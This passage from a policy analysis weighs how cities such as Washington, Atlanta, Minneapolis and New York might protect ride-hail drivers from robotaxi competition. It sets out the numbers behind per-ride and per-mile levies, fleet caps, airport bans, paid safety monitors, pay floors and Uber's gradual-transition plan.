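| Minneapolis | Paid human monitor in each robotaxi | Under consideration in September 2026 |
| Atlanta | Fee per ride, airport ban, fleet cap, data reporting | Union proposals, August 2026 |
| New York City | Political opposition to any robotaxi service | Waymo still shut out in June 2026 |
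| China | Halt to new licences for driverless cars | Introduced in 2026 after the Wuhan failure |

The Washington bill was the most detailed attempt to link robotaxis to help for drivers. According to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), the final version would have let drivers bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally can't do under US federal labour law. It would also have let regulators limit remote operators' hours and the number of cars each one covers.

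The DC council's transportation committee blocked a bill to bring autonomous vehicles to the city (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Council members and activists had been debating job losses and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). The city's existing rules allow only testing with an operator in the car, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The vote therefore protects drivers from robotaxi competition for now, but leaves them without the bargaining rights in the bill.

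Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, and the city of Atlanta can't adopt some of the union's proposals without action by the state.

### Levies and retraining

The Atlanta union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride. The money would go into a transition fund for training, grants and other programmes for displaced drivers. Ramsey argues that companies that profit from replacing workers should help them find other work.

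Waymo had just over 200 cars in Atlanta in September 2026. At 19 rides a day each, they would give about 1.4 million rides a year, and the fee would raise between $0.7 million and $1.4 million. If each car does the work of four drivers, as Uber estimates for California, the fund would have roughly $870 to $1,730 a year for each driver whose work the cars replace. That might pay for a short course but not for the driver's rent during it.

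It is also hard to decide who should get the money. A driver who keeps working for 10% less pay may lose more over a year than one who drove only a few evening shifts and quit, but a fund for "displaced" drivers could miss the first one entirely. The city could instead pay everyone who drove at least, say, 500 hours in the year before robotaxis arrived. Some of the money would go to people who lost nothing, but drivers would not have to prove that Waymo reduced their earnings.

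Either approach needs the platforms' records, so the union has good reason to demand more data. Reporting rules alone don't pay anyone, but a city that knew each driver's hours and earnings could direct a fund to those who lost most. The Washington bill's reporting rule covered crashes, and Truslow and Higgins recommend data reporting tied to safety goals, but neither would show what happened to drivers' income.

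The Washington bill would have charged 7.5 cents a mile instead of a fee per ride. At Waymo's past average of 6.3 miles driven per trip, that comes to 47 cents a ride. A mileage fee also discourages empty driving. But after administrative costs, half the revenue would have gone to public transport, and only a quarter to retraining, for three years. Joseph Greenwald & Laake, a law firm, notes that the city has a budget deficit, which gives officials other uses for such money.

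The fee would have raised about $4.1 million a year if 800 cars, the most the bill allowed, had driven Waymo's usual mileage. About $1 million of that would have gone to retraining, or $320 for each of the 3,200 drivers whose work those cars might replace. The training would have been for jobs in the autonomous-vehicle industry. But 800 cars would need only about 280 depot workers at the ratio assumed for Nashville, so courses for other occupations would help more drivers.

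Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. By the same estimate of four drivers per car, its 4,000 cars replace the work of 16,000 drivers, so the fund would provide $1,250 for each, and less as the fleet grew. Waymo's *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026) also announces 28 scholarships for students and working technicians at technical and community colleges, so a displaced driver would have to enrol to benefit.

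A $1 levy on a Waymo fare of around $20 would raise it by about 5%. That would hardly slow the rollout, so the levy could help compensate drivers but would do little to preserve their work.

### Fleet caps

A cap on the number of robotaxis limits how much work they can take from drivers, whether or not anyone can identify which drivers would have lost it. The Washington bill allowed 200 cars per operator and 800 in total. An earlier version let the transport department raise the limit, but the final version required new legislation to do so.

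The city's Chamber of Commerce argued that the cap would make the service too expensive, according to Joseph Greenwald & Laake. A limit per operator also makes matching worse. If four companies each ran 200 cars on separate apps, the average pickup would take twice as long as with all 800 on one app.

The Institute for Progress's *Testimony on Washington DC’s Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* argues that even a cap several times higher would not materially increase congestion, because robotaxis would still make only a minimal share of the city's car trips. But ride-hailing is also a small part of all travel, so a fleet too small to affect traffic could still take a good deal of drivers' work.

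Much of the harm from a cap would fall on riders and other road users. At Waymo's mileage and crash rates, 1,000 more robotaxis would be in about 214 fewer injury crashes a year than average motorists driving the same distance, and about 14 fewer serious ones. The reduction in injury crashes falls to 84 if the robotaxis replace ride-hail drivers who crash half as often as average motorists. Robotaxi rides that replace bus trips may prevent no crashes. The same 1,000 cars could replace 2,000 full-time driving jobs. A cap is less certain to deprive riders of cheap fares, because Waymo has charged more than Uber in the Bay Area, although competition from Waymo may have held fares down there.

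A temporary cap would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, told Reuters that in the short run new jobs have to appear fast enough to offset the loss of old ones. He thought China didn't need to move at top speed because it was already at the forefront. If the cap rose by a fixed amount each year, drivers would have time to leave, and anyone considering a five-year car loan would know how much competition to expect.

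### Airport bans and human monitors

The Atlanta union also wants to stop robotaxis from picking up passengers at Hartsfield-Jackson airport, a reliable source of rides for its members. A ban would protect a known group of drivers at little administrative cost. However, if airport work became more profitable than other driving, more drivers would queue there, and longer waits would cancel much of the gain. Robotaxis would also have to leave empty after dropping passengers off, which would add traffic.

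Airports could charge robotaxis instead. San Francisco's airport collected $5.50 for each ride-hail vehicle, according to Mission Local's *Waymo rolls toward San Francisco airport showdown brewing* (2024). An airport with such a charge could add a contribution to a drivers' fund without a new collection system. Mission Local expected the Teamsters union to oppose Waymo's access to the San Francisco airport.

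A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require robotaxis to carry human safety monitors who earn at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). At an illustrative $16 an hour, a monitor would add $1.48 to each paid mile in the earlier cost example, raising the robotaxi's cost to $4.11 a mile, compared with a $3.33 fare with a human driver. Few companies would operate on those terms, so the ordinance would probably create few monitor jobs but preserve driving jobs by keeping robotaxis out.

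New York City has kept Waymo out without such a rule. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes this to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Keeping robotaxis out protects drivers' income more fully than any fund, but riders lose the choice of a robotaxi and any safety gain.

### Pay floors

A pay floor raises drivers' pay for the work that remains, but it also increases what a company saves by replacing them. In the earlier cost example, a robotaxi was cheaper than a driver paid $28 an hour if it worked at least 2,700 hours a year. With a floor of $32, it would need to work only about 2,060 hours, so companies could profitably use robotaxis for more of the day.

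Uber makes this argument in its policy paper, warning that where benefits and protections depend on fares, robotaxi companies may favour cities with high labour costs and more quickly displace the workers those rules protect. Uber would save money if cities weakened such rules, but the incentive it describes is real, and Castro and Frazelle's finding that higher wages can leave a platform with fewer drivers is consistent with its argument.

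The danger is smaller where a city limits robotaxis or keeps them out, as New York does, because companies then can't respond to a higher pay floor by adding robotaxis. A minimum payment per trip doesn't make up for lost trips, but an hourly minimum that includes waiting time would, although the platform could respond by letting fewer drivers log in.

On a platform with both robotaxis and human drivers, drivers' income depends on which car gets the next request. Pay floors don't address this, but collective bargaining might, because a union could negotiate over dispatch priority as well as pay.

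### Uber's transition plan

Uber accepts that drivers in many cities will face fewer or different trips over time. It proposes to introduce robotaxis gradually on a network that also includes human drivers, a plan that would also keep riders on Uber's app. The company says it will support research into the effects in each market, but it sets no timetable and promises drivers no specific amount of money.

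Uber reports that drivers' earnings held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis were available through its app, but that utilisation and hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they weren't. Gridwise's data for late 2025 show a similar pattern. But San Francisco and Los Angeles also have the largest Waymo fleets, so the number of robotaxis could explain the difference just as well as the choice of app.

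Hiring fewer drivers is the most concrete part of Uber's approach. In the earlier dispatch example, 200 robotaxis displaced 250 of 1,000 drivers. If a quarter of drivers leave each year, Uber could reach that reduction in a year by hiring no one, and the drivers who stayed would keep their income. If all the robotaxis arrived within three months, only about 60 drivers would have left, and the rest would share the loss of income.

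Uber can set that pace only for cars on its own app. Once Waymo launches its separate service in Atlanta and Austin in 2028, it can add cars at its own pace, regardless of Uber's plans for its drivers. A hiring freeze also shuts out people who would have started driving after losing another job, and Uber itself says many people use its platform as a safety net.
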